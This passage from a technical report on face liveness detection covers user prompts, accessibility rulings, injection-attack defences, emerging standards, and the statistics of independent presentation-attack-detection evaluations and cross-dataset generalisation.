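For a blink prompt, the software tracks landmarks around each eye and divides the eye's height by its width. It might require the ratio to fall below 0.15 and recover within half a second of closing. For a head turn, it estimates the head's angle and checks that it changes in the requested direction. These rules stop a still photo, and they stop a recorded video unless it happens to contain the right movements at the right time.

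Prompts work best when an attacker can't predict them. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first draft of an international standard, gives the example of asking the user to turn their head left then right, or right then left. A recording of one sequence would pass half the time. If the system picks a new sequence at random for each of three attempts, the recording would have an 87.5% chance of passing at least once. The draft suggests having more than a hundred possible sequences. Three prompts, each chosen from five movements, allow 125 sequences, so a recording of one would pass 0.8% of the time, or 2.4% over three attempts.

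Someone wearing a mask can turn their head when prompted, and so can someone using software that alters their face live. But according to the draft, fakes generated live usually have more visible defects than ones an attacker has had time to polish. Prompts still help by forcing attackers to use a lower-quality fake.

User prompts also take time. If each traveller answers three prompts of two seconds each, an airport with 50,000 travellers a day adds a combined 83 hours of waiting per day. There is little published evidence on the error rate of a blink or head-turn prompt alone, because tests usually measure the error rate of whole products.

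A check can be unpredictable without requiring the user to move. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes active responses, where the user deliberately does something, from passive ones, where the system changes the capture and looks for the effect. For example, the system can use coloured light, or it can send the camera random commands to change focus, which should blur and sharpen the picture at the right moments. Such checks show that the video is live about as well as a blink does.

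### People who cannot respond

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun went to an ICICI Bank branch in India to open an account, and staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph". NDTV's *How Acid Attack Survivor's KYC Struggle Led To Top Court's Landmark Verdict* reports that she couldn't blink because of injuries from an acid attack. She and other survivors went to court, as did Amar Jain, who is blind.

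On 30 April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*, the Supreme Court of India ordered the Reserve Bank of India to issue guidelines on ways to confirm that a customer is live "beyond the traditional 'blinking of eyes'". The court accepted that identity checks are necessary to prevent fraud. It ordered that customers be able to use a video call in which blinking isn't mandatory, though it didn't ban blink prompts, and that the paper process for phone contracts continue. It also required that an officer with the power to overrule the software review rejections caused by accessibility problems.

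Replacing the blink with another movement would not be enough, because the court also said that some of the petitioners couldn't move their heads or position their faces inside a frame. A blind customer may have as much trouble with a passive check that requires a well-centred face.

The Department of Telecommunications sent phone companies its *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025) within two weeks of the ruling. According to Che, the Reserve Bank amended its rules in August 2025, and by January 2026 the National Housing Bank was telling housing lenders to comply. It is less clear whether the apps now work for these customers.

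An average error rate barely shows that a blink check excludes people who can't blink. Suppose 0.5% of applicants can't blink and the check wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else. The overall BPCER is 0.995 × 1% + 0.5% ≈ 1.5%, which many operators would accept. But among 100,000 applicants, 500 would fail every time. If all the volunteers in a test could blink, the measured BPCER would be 1%.

Face Equality International's 2024 survey, *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, asked adults with scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and other facial differences how well various systems worked for them. For each system, the table includes only respondents who had tried it.

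| System | Never or only occasionally worked | Sometimes worked | Usually or always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| Bank and similar secure apps | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Phone unlock | 22% | 16% | 62% |

The survey had 60 respondents, and the percentages could come from as few as 26 people for e-gates, 28 for apps and 37 for phones. People who had experienced problems may have been more likely to respond, and there was no comparison group without facial differences. The figures also don't separate problems with spoof detection from problems with other steps. One person said an app "would not approve that I was human", which sounds like a liveness check, while another couldn't finish setting up face unlock because the phone kept prompting them to raise their chin. Face Equality International saw hints that people whose faces move differently had more trouble,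 but says the data are insufficient to confirm it.

Phone owners have more choice than bank customers. Che reports that Apple lets owners set up Face ID without turning their head and switch off the requirement to look at the screen with open eyes. Switching off that requirement removes a safeguard, but the owner accepts the risk for their own phone. A bank can't let every applicant switch off a check, because fraudsters would do so too. It needs to offer an alternative of similar strength, and a video call is a good alternative only if the bank also checks that the video is real.

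### Why injected video can pass

In an injection attack, the false data never passes through the lens, so there may be no paper, screen or mask for PAD to find. An injected old recording of the victim shows real skin, natural movement and perhaps even a pulse. It contains no moiré bands or paper texture for even a perfect PAD system to detect. A deepfake, a video in which software has generated or replaced the face, may contain flaws around the mouth or eyes, but these differ from the flaws of a print.

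Injection is also easier to repeat. Someone who holds up masks in front of a phone might manage 20 attempts a day. At a 1% success rate, they would need five days on average for one success. An automated attack making 10,000 attempts a day at the same rate would succeed 100 times a day on average, unless the operator limits attempts. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* make the same point about scale.

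*Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) describes a toolkit that makes fake photos and videos appear to come from a live camera. The report is evidence that some attackers no longer need to write their own software. It doesn't establish how often the toolkit succeeds against well-protected apps.

### Checking the device and the data

The ISO/IEC draft divides defences into those that block the route false data takes into the system and those that recognise the data as false. It recommends using both, so that an attacker has to get past both.

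Attestation is a defence of the first kind. The bank's server sends the phone a new random number, which a protected chip signs together with a statement about the operating system and the app. The server then checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys. An old reply contains the wrong number, and a modified app should produce the wrong statement. Attestation checks the software but not what the camera sees, and it can fail if the attacker finds a flaw in the phone. It also shuts out customers whose older phones don't support it.

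In signed capture, the camera or a secure chip computes a short digital fingerprint of each frame and signs it, so changing even one pixel afterwards invalidates the signature. If only the app signs the frame, an attacker can still replace it before it reaches the app. Signing inside the camera prevents this, but the experts quoted by Biometric Update think it is unlikely to become mandatory soon, and many webcams and phone cameras remain unprotected. A signed image can still show a printed photo, so the operator also needs presentation attack detection (PAD).

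Virtual-camera detection looks for software that poses as a camera and for emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. The check is quick and invisible to the user, but it relies on information from a device that the attacker may control. It also looks for signs of known tools, so it will miss new tools that lack those signs. Some honest people use virtual cameras, for example to blur their background in meetings, so an app that blocks these cameras should display the reason.

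Server-side checks compare the video with other information that an attacker would have to fake to match. If a phone's motion sensor records a turn of 2° and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distant background should shift by about 35 pixels. If the background stays still, the video doesn't match the sensor reading. The server can also look for an unexpected resolution, or for frames identical to those of an earlier session, since random camera noise makes an exact repeat practically impossible. The draft says the server should choose the sequence of prompts or coloured light, encrypt it and preferably check the response itself, because software on the attacker's phone could otherwise reveal or change the sequence.

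### The European specification and the ISO/IEC draft

The ISO/IEC standards for presentation attacks do not cover injection attacks. In Europe, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), covers them. CEN, the European standards committee, approved it provisionally for three years and asks members after two years whether to make it a full standard.

CEN separates the injection attack method, the route into the system, from the injection attack instrument, the false image or video. Evaluators rate each successful attack by the time, expertise and equipment it took, and by how much access the attacker needed to the product and to the victim's face. Its specification doesn't cover PAD testing or the quality of cryptographic components such as secure chips, even though attestation and signed capture depend on cryptography.

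A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one. Its project page, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the publication date. A separate standard for deepfakes, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an earlier stage.

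The first ISO/IEC draft requires evaluators to try at least ten combinations of method and instrument type. They look for weaknesses rather than estimating a rate, so an attack that works twice is enough to prove a vulnerability. Attacks rated as harder than the test level don't count against the product. Evaluators also test honest users, but the draft's example of too many false alarms is a rate above 15%, so a product could reject one honest user in seven and still stay below it.

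Some European companies will soon have to pass the test. An EU regulation on EUR-Lex names a technical standard, ETSI TS 119 461, for checking people's identities before issuing them certain legally recognised digital certificates. According to a clause quoted by FF News, remote checks at the standard's stricter level require an accredited laboratory to test injection defences at CEN's level "High" before the end of 2026. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that the deadline also covers presentation attacks and matcher performance. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that issuing credentials to the EU's planned digital identity wallets requires the same injection and presentation tests.

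Buyers should check for the word "High" rather than a number, because High is level 3 in the ETSI clause but level 2 in FIDO Alliance's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*.

### Evaluations in 2026

The results published in 2026 are all passes:

| Product | Laboratory | Test | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| iProov | Ingenium | 40 days, at least 3 methods and 15 instruments | None |
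| Aware | BixeLab | 600 attempts, 4 methods and 10 types of instrument | None |
| Idemia | BixeLab | No counts published | None |

iProov (2026) says the laboratory couldn't establish any injection method, so it never got as far as delivering the fake faces. That is a good result for the device and data checks, but it provides no evidence on whether the software would recognise a deepfake if someone later found a way in.

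ID Tech Wire (2026) gives the most detail on Aware, whose test had 900 scenarios and no false alarms. None of the 600 injection attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.5% if the attempts were independent. But the attempts used four methods and ten types of instrument. If the laboratory spread them evenly over the 40 combinations, each combination had 15 attempts, and 15 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 18%. If the other 300 scenarios involved honest users, the true BPCER could be as high as 1%.

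Burt (2026) reports the third result in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. Vendors have little reason to publicise a failure, so a list of passes doesn't show how many products would fail.

These certificates can also go out of date without any change to the product. An attack's rating depends on the effort it takes, and a ready-made toolkit reduces that effort. An attack that was too difficult to count in one year's test may therefore count in the next. An operator should ask the vendor when the laboratory ran the test, on which version of the software and with which methods.

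## What independent tests of spoof detection measure and show

When a vendor tests its own presentation attack detection (PAD), it chooses which attacks and phones to use and which results to publish. Government agencies, universities and commercial laboratories run tests in which the vendor makes only some of these choices. Most of these tests use the error rates defined in ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for PAD testing. Agencies and universities compare many products on the same attacks, while a laboratory usually checks a single product under contract and confirms that it passed.

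### How a test runs

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test spoof detection and report the results, but it doesn't set error rates that a product has to meet. Testers choose several species of attack instrument, present each one many times, and mix in genuine presentations.

iBeta's *Rank One PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) describes a typical case. iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado, tested a product on a Samsung Galaxy S20+ by alternating one honest presentation with three attacks. It continued until each of five species had 150 attacks and 50 honest presentations. After each presentation, the phone displayed either "Live Capture" or "Spoof Detected". None of the 750 attacks passed as live, so the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) was 0%.

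Sometimes the software gives no answer, for example because it can't find a face. The standard has a separate rate for these cases, but testers still have to decide how they affect the other rates. In NIST's evaluation, Ngan and colleagues counted every failure to process an image as a detected attack. That makes sense for a gate that turns away anyone whose image it can't process. But software that crashed on every image would then have an APCER of 0%, and only its BPCER of 100% would reveal the problem.

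An average APCER can hide a species that always gets through, and it also depends on how many examples of each species the testers happened to collect. Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, report the results of a contest run by Clarkson University in the US and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. The winning image algorithm had an average APCER of 8.5%. It caught every silicone mask and missed 3.6% of replays, but it missed 35% of faces projected onto a flat surface. The test set had 8,510 replay images and 1,400 projections, and if those two numbers had been swapped, the average would have been 23%.

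The contest ranked entries by ACER, the mean of APCER and BPCER, although ISO/IEC had already deprecated it for industry evaluations. The top two image algorithms show why:

| Algorithm | Average APCER | BPCER | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (anonymous) | 8.52% | 1.34% | 4.93% |
| IDLiveFace | 0.46% | 10.60% | 5.53% |

The winner let through 18 times as many attacks as the runner-up, so a bank worried about fraud would probably prefer the runner-up.

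### NIST's 2023 baseline

NIST's 2023 evaluation is still a useful baseline because it was large and NIST kept the test images secret. In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms, all passive software that judges an existing picture or video. NIST tested them on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. It named only the types of attack that several developers could detect well, so that developers wouldn't tune their software to the others.

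The table gives APCER for impersonation attacks, with each threshold set so that the algorithm flagged 1% of honest images. The last column gives results for one algorithm from the vendor ID R&D.

| Attack type | Images | Best | Tenth best | ID R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
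| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 59% | 42% |

ID R&D's algorithm was the best of the 82 tested at detecting zoomed-in photos and screens, and one of four that detected all the ordinary ones. But it missed 42% of the attacks of two undisclosed types. Testing it only with photos and tablets would not have revealed this weakness.

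Photos and screens were harder to detect when the view was zoomed in so that it no longer showed their edges or the hands holding them. Algorithms from Idemia and Alice Biometrics both missed none in the ordinary views. In the zoomed views, Idemia's missed 2.8%, and Alice Biometrics' dropped out of the top ten, which means it missed about 6% or more. Both had probably learned to look for edges or hands. In the evasion test, however, an algorithm from Face Direct missed fewer of the zoomed views (30%) than of the ordinary ones (47%), although Ngan and colleagues write that errors rose for all algorithms.

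The type 4 attack remained hard to detect. To catch 99% of these attacks, even the best algorithm had to flag 20% of genuine images as attacks. NIST used only attack instruments that were already publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them.

A PAD function's miss rate can depend heavily on whether the developer built it to detect impersonation or evasion. NIST tested both of CyberLink's functions on the same type 7 impersonation images, with a few more added in the evasion test. At the same false alarm rate, the impersonation function missed 1.2% of its images and the evasion function missed 52%. An operator buying PAD for a watchlist should therefore ask for evasion results rather than rely on a good impersonation score.

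NIST also had 538 honest videos and 79 impersonation videos, each with a still image from the same session. Many algorithms did better with video, but small differences mean little with so few attacks. One of Kakao Brain's algorithms missed 1% of the stills and 4% of the videos, a difference of about two attacks. The small sample also explains an odd result for HyperVerge, whose BPCER was 100% with stills and 7% with video when NIST limited APCER to 1%. One missed attack out of 79 is 1.3%, so meeting the limit required catching all 79. If the software scored even one attack image as entirely genuine, it would have to reject everybody to catch that attack.

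#### Combining several detectors

Ngan and colleagues then added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. NIST's scores run from −1 for an honest presentation to +1 for an attack. In this invented example, a detector flags anything above 0:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Honest user | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

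Detector 2 gets both cases wrong, but the summed score gets both right. Adding scores helps when detectors make different mistakes, but not when an attack fools them all. In NIST's test, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and on most types of evasion attack. The gain may be slightly overstated if NIST chose the four algorithms by their results on the same images. An operator would also have to license and run four products, and set a new threshold whenever one changed.

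Initial checks of images without spoofing attempts found no clear tendency across algorithms to flag one race or sex more often, although individual algorithms differed. The evaluation didn't cover depth sensors, user prompts or injection attacks. Current algorithms are probably better than those of early 2023.

### Two US homeland security tests

The Department of Homeland Security has tested complete products with volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility, first in the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration and then in the 2025 rally whose selfie-matching results appear earlier in this report. Both included a separate test of PAD.

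The demonstration tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. One system missed 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, while the median miss rate was 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

According to *IDLive® Face*, a page from the vendor ID R&D, four of 21 systems met the department's 3% limit for APCER, presumably those same four. If the median of 2% covers all 21 systems, at least 11 stayed within that limit on screens and prints. At least seven of those must then have failed because of more elaborate instruments.

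Active systems often rejected honest users. The best system accepted 94% of them, the median 85% and the worst 41%. Error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those 46 and over. At those rates, a service with a fifth of its customers in the older group would turn away about 11% of honest users, and a pension provider with four fifths in that group would turn away about 18%.

False alarm rates also varied by phone. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, the company's product met the 3% limit for false alarms on both Android phones but missed it on the iPhone 14. ID R&D puts the product's false alarm rate (BPCER) at 8.5%. If that is an equally weighted average of the three phones, the rate on the iPhone was at least 19.5%. A bank that tested the product only on Android would have greatly underestimated complaints from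 iPhone customers.

The rally's PAD results, published in March 2026, cover six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* explains that volunteers in the demonstration used the active systems live, while the passive ones processed samples collected earlier. The rally made the same distinction. This makes the comparison uneven, because only the active systems could lose volunteers who gave up while taking the picture.

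Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems flagged few enough honest users, but only Paravision's also caught enough attacks. Among the active systems, only Idemia's met every minimum requirement. The table also shows what each error rate would mean for an operator with 100,000 honest sessions and 100 attacks.

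| System | APCER | BPCER | Attacks missed | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 1.7 | Under 500 |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3.3 | 4,800 |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 0 | 6,000 |

Paravision's system took 2.3 seconds to process a sample. A session with Idemia's system took 23 seconds on average, including the user's time, and a session with Identy.io's took about 18 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

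Identy.io's system stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit for BPCER. In this example, it would prevent 1.7 more frauds than Paravision's but flag at least 5,500 more honest users. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than about 3,200 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $2 in staff time, a missed attack would have to cost about $6,500, which is quite possible for a bank but unlikely for an office door.

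Idemia passed with a rate of 4.8% and Identy.io fell short with 6%, but the difference may be due to chance. If each rate came from about 660 people, as in the demonstration, its standard deviation is almost one percentage point.

Paravision reports that the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times as high as Paravision's, or about 14%. Incode, another vendor, came second among the passive systems by that measure and also presents itself as a top performer. Both claims can be true because most products miss a large share of attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, Aware's passive system stopped every attack in class C, the class that takes the most money or equipment, but still failed to meet the overall limit, so its errors must have come from cheaper attacks.

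Incode refers readers to the Maryland Test Facility's website for the full results, but the site lists the systems under codes such as PAD-P 9. Each company can choose to reveal its code only if it did well, so a buyer can't find out which product missed 88% of screens and prints. Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports that the next round will use harder datasets and add deepfake detection, and that DHS plans to name the systems in the following round.

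### The university benchmark of September 2026

The third LivDet-Face contest took place in 2026. Its organisers were the Center for Identification Technology Research, Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte (Jadhav, 2026). Eleven teams entered 19 image algorithms, 11 video algorithms and one complete system (Incode, 2026). The organisers tested them on ten types of attack, including a new mask with skin-tone make-up, and kept all the test data secret.

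Incode won the video category with an ACER of 4.74%, compared with 8.94% for the next team. Its announcement doesn't give APCER and BPCER separately. The winner of the 2024 video category had an ACER of 4.13%, but the attacks have changed since then, so the higher figure doesn't show that detectors got worse. Mitek (2026), ID R&D's parent company, took the top three places in the image category but announced no error rates.

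LivDet-Face tests how algorithms perform at a threshold fixed in advance, which NIST's evaluation does not. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold after seeing its scores, so its results show how well the algorithm could separate attacks from honest users with an ideal setting. In the 2024 LivDet-Face contest, the organisers set the threshold at 50 out of 100, and developers had to scale their scores to suit it without seeing the data. Seven of the nine image algorithms flagged more than 18% of images of honest users, and one flagged 98%. Some of these errors were failures to find a face, which the contest counted against the algorithm. The rest probably came partly from badly placed thresholds, and an operator can make the same mistake when installing a product.

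The contest also shows that a percentage from a small sample can be very imprecise. In 2024, the only complete system, a camera with depth and heat sensors from the company Dermalog, missed three out of ten high-quality masks. That 30% miss rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

### What a laboratory pass proves

Many vendors advertise that a laboratory has confirmed their product at Level 1, 2 or 3. A higher level means more demanding attacks. At Level 2, iBeta limits the test to 24 hours for each instrument. BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, uses class C instruments at Level 3. Its Level 5 covers injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*, so it isn't a harder version of the same test.

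The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that issued iProov's certificate, has its own requirements for biometric products. These sort attack instruments into levels A to C, which Igene and colleagues also used for their contest. A FIDO certificate can come with a measured false rejection rate, as iProov's did, but a laboratory's confirmation of a PAD level often comes without one.

Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* gives iBeta's pass limits as 0% for APCER and often 15% for BPCER. Under a 15% limit, a product could reject 37 of the 250 honest presentations in a Level 2 test like Rank One's and still pass. iBeta's public confirmation shows only that the product met the limits, and many vendors don't publish their BPCER.

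By the rule of three, an APCER of 0% in 300 independent attempts is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, and only for the instruments in the test. The published passes differ a lot in how many attempts stand behind them:

| Test | Attacks | Upper limit, all attacks pooled | Upper limit for each species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics, iBeta Level 1 | 900 | 0.3% | 2% with 150 attacks each |
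| Rank One, iBeta Level 2 | 750 | 0.4% | 2% with 150 attacks each |
| Oz Forensics, BixeLab Level 3 | 100 | 3% | 11% with 25 attacks each |

The Innovatrics count comes from Biometric Update's *Innovatrics passive liveness biometrics excels in iBeta presentation attack detection test*, which doesn't give the number of attack species. The Oz Forensics count comes from Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab*. BixeLab used four species, and the figure of 25 attacks per species is an assumption.

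The statistics are weakest at the highest level, presumably because good masks are expensive. Even if those masks could defeat Oz Forensics' product in one attempt out of ten, all 25 attempts might well have failed. The mask attacks also imitated only five people, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. The result for honest users is weaker still. Ten people made 50 transactions without a false alarm, but the software could always reject a kind of face found in a quarter of the population, and a group of ten might still include nobody with that kind of face.

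A mediocre product can also pass by luck. If its true APCER is 1% for one species and zero for the others, it has a 22% chance of making no errors in 150 attacks with that species. If the vendor could repeat the test after a failure, the product would have a 53% chance of passing within three tries, and the public would see only the passing result.

Requiring a Level 1 laboratory pass would still keep out the worst products, because a system that misses 88% of screens and prints has practically no chance of passing a test with 150 attacks per species. But a buyer can't use a list of passes to choose between good products, because every product on the list has the same result.

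### Known attacks, fixed versions and no live attacker

A test result applies to the exact product the laboratory examined. iBeta's *CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers an April 2026 test of version 1.0.0 of an app from the company CMC ATI, run on an iPhone 11 with iOS 17.5.1. Apple introduced that phone in 2019, and many of the app's users will have newer ones with different cameras. The homeland security results show that changing the phone alone can turn a pass into a failure. An operator should therefore ask the vendor for results on the phones its customers use.

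Testers can present only attacks they know about. NIST kept some of its instruments secret and LivDet-Face withheld two types in 2024, which stops developers from preparing for the exact test. The testers still had to think of those instruments and obtain them. A mask made by a new method isn't in any of these samples, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on its success rate, however many prints the laboratory has tried.

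Most tests also use a fixed number of attempts, while a real attacker can stop at the first success. If APCER is 1% and attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also change the lighting or angle after each rejection and keep whatever worked best, so later attempts may succeed more often than the first ones. NIST's tests on stored images don't measure the effect of these adjustments, and neither do the homeland security tests that fed samples to passive systems.

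In one respect, these tests overstate how often attacks would succeed. They measure PAD without the matcher, which would reject some of the masks that get past PAD. Paravision's APCER of 1.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often an attacker using the rally's instruments would get into someone's account. An operator can measure the actual rate by presenting a few hundred attacks to its own installation, with both PAD and the matcher switched on, and counting how many are accepted.

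## Why spoof detectors fail on new attacks and cameras, and how they are updated

A spoof detector can learn to recognise a room or a printer instead of a spoof. If all the live images in a collection come from one office and all the attacks from one printer, a network can reach zero errors by relying on the wallpaper or the tint of the ink. Researchers call this a shortcut. Testing on more images from the same collection won't reveal it, because they show the same wallpaper and ink.

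Detectors are more likely to learn shortcuts from small datasets. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) trained detectors on MSU-MFSD, a public dataset of prints and screen replays. They took 798 live frames from its training set, using up to 20 per video, so the frames may come from as few as 40 videos.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

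The standard test is to train a detector on some datasets and test it on one it has never seen. Researchers mostly use four public datasets of print and replay attacks: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. Lorenz and colleagues trained detectors on each of the four and tested them on all four, which gives four same-dataset results and twelve on unseen datasets. They froze 24 large pretrained encoders and trained only a linear classifier on each one's output. For comparison, they fully trained two networks designed for spoof detection, DeepPixBiS and FSFM-FAS.

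| Detector | ACER, same dataset | ACER, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, frozen | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FSFM-FAS | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| DINOv3-giant, frozen | 5.7% | 41.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, frozen | 12.6% | 31.6% |

Given 100 attacks and 100 honest users, InternViT-6B would make about three errors on familiar data and 64 on unfamiliar data. CLIP ViT-B/32 made eight times as many errors as InternViT-6B on familiar data but slightly fewer on unfamiliar data. A buyer can therefore learn very little about how a detector will perform at a new site from its error rate on familiar data.

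After training on Replay-Attack, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset, but its average classification error rate (ACER) on CASIA-FASD was 61.3%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that some feature that distinguished live faces in Replay-Attack was more common among attacks in CASIA-FASD.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model, InternVL3-8B. Training a small network on the model's "yes" and "no" probabilities cut the error on the same dataset from 31.3% to 16.2%, but raised the error on unseen datasets from 33.4% to 36.0%.

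Training on one small dataset is a harsh test, and a vendor would normally use far more data. In a milder test, researchers train on three of the datasets and test on the fourth. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with DINOFAS, the detector that measures an image's distance from a reference point for live faces, and found an average HTER of 9.1%. The rate was 3.8% when they tested on MSU-MFSD and 17.3% when they tested on Replay-Attack.

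The average may make DINOFAS look better than it is. The same encoder, adapted with LoRA and an ordinary classifier, had an HTER of 10.9%. Every version of DINOFAS with a component removed or changed did worse, at 12.1% to 14.2%, and only the final combination did better. The researchers compared these versions on the same four datasets, so they may have chosen settings that happen to suit those datasets.

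The best encoder to start from also depends on the test. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) trained on three datasets at a time and found that a variant of DINOv2 was the most consistent. In Lorenz and colleagues' single-dataset test, the largest version of that variant had an error rate of 39.7% on unseen data, much higher than CLIP's.

### New cameras, new instruments and new users

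Testing a detector on a new dataset changes the cameras, the attack instruments and the people at once, so an operator can't tell from the error rate which change caused the errors. Other tests are designed to separate the effects of these changes.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained DINOFAS on recordings from five of the six phones in OULU-NPU and tested it on the sixth. Its ACER was 0.2%. The rooms, printers and screens were the same throughout, so an unfamiliar phone probably explains little of the 9.1% error across datasets. When the phone, the surroundings and the printer or screen all changed together, the ACER rose to 2.9%, and the detector missed 5% of attacks.

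Larger changes in capture conditions reduce accuracy more. For *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues filmed 250 volunteers at distances from 1 to 100 m, using a phone and a camera with a telephoto lens. They trained networks to distinguish live faces, spoofs, and live people wearing items such as hats or scarves. The table shows the accuracy of EfficientNet, their best network overall.

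| Distance | Pixels between the eyes, phone | Accuracy, phone | Accuracy, telephoto camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 607 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 m | 61 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 50 m | 12 | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| 75 m | 8 | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| 100 m | 6 | 93.2% | 98.1% |

The training data covered all five distances, so a detector trained only on close-up selfies would probably do worse. Another network, MobileNetV3, fell to 64.9% with the phone at 75 m. The researchers recommend using phone-grade cameras for spoof detection only up to 50 m.

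The 93.2% result at 100 m is suspiciously good, because at that distance the phone's image of a face is about 14 pixels wide, too small to show printer dots or skin texture. The researchers say low resolution forces the networks to rely on outlines. The networks could also be using clothes or the background, because each crop includes a margin around the face. Such cues may be useless at a real airport. The test also had only 26 people.

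Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, used camera glasses to film 50 people showing their own faces and 15 people wearing silicone masks, either sitting in a car or walking towards the person with the glasses. They set each threshold to miss 1% of attacks in validation data from the same setting as the training data.

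| Training | Test | Attacks missed (APCER) | Honest images flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Walking | Walking | 5.2% | 24.7% |
| Walking | Car | 0.04% | 38.4% |
| Car | Walking | 20.5% | 2.0% |

The detector trained on images from cars missed a fifth of the attacks by people who were walking, while the one trained on people walking wrongly flagged 38.4% of the genuine images from cars. An operator therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar setting will only cause false alarms. These rates are extremely uncertain because the 297,000 images show only four masks, and each run used just one of them for testing. The 95% confidence interval for the 38.4% runs from 0% to 99.9%.

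Ibrahim and colleagues tested DINOFAS on each of the 14 attack types in the SiW-Mv2 dataset after training it on the other 13. The average HTER was 4.3%. It was 0% for paper masks, 0.4% for silicone masks and 19.6% for novelty glasses that cover the eyes. Ordinary prints were the second hardest, at 9.9%, even though the training data included screens and paper masks. Even a well-known attack can therefore cause errors if it is absent from the training data.

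Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained detectors on African and East Asian faces and tested them on Central Asian ones. ResNet18, a convolutional network, flagged 10.4% of the live Central Asian images as attacks. DeiT-S, a transformer, flagged 2.9% of them, compared with 0.7% of live African images and 0.5% of live East Asian ones.

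These figures should be read with caution. The table for DeiT-S lists the same number of images and the same error rates for Central Asian faces and for silicone masks, so the researchers may have pooled the two. They also adjusted the brightness and contrast of African faces differently from the others, which a live system could do only if it had data on each user's ethnicity.

Much of ResNet18's error came from its threshold. Its overall ACER was 5.2%, almost entirely from false alarms, but a threshold that made the two error rates equal would have put both at 1.9%. For DeiT-S, both would have been 0.9%. When scores have shifted like this but live faces and attacks are still easy to separate, an operator can correct most of the error by choosing a new threshold from presentations by people known to be honest. The operator also has to stage some attacks to check how many more the new threshold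 lets through.

### Aligning live faces across datasets

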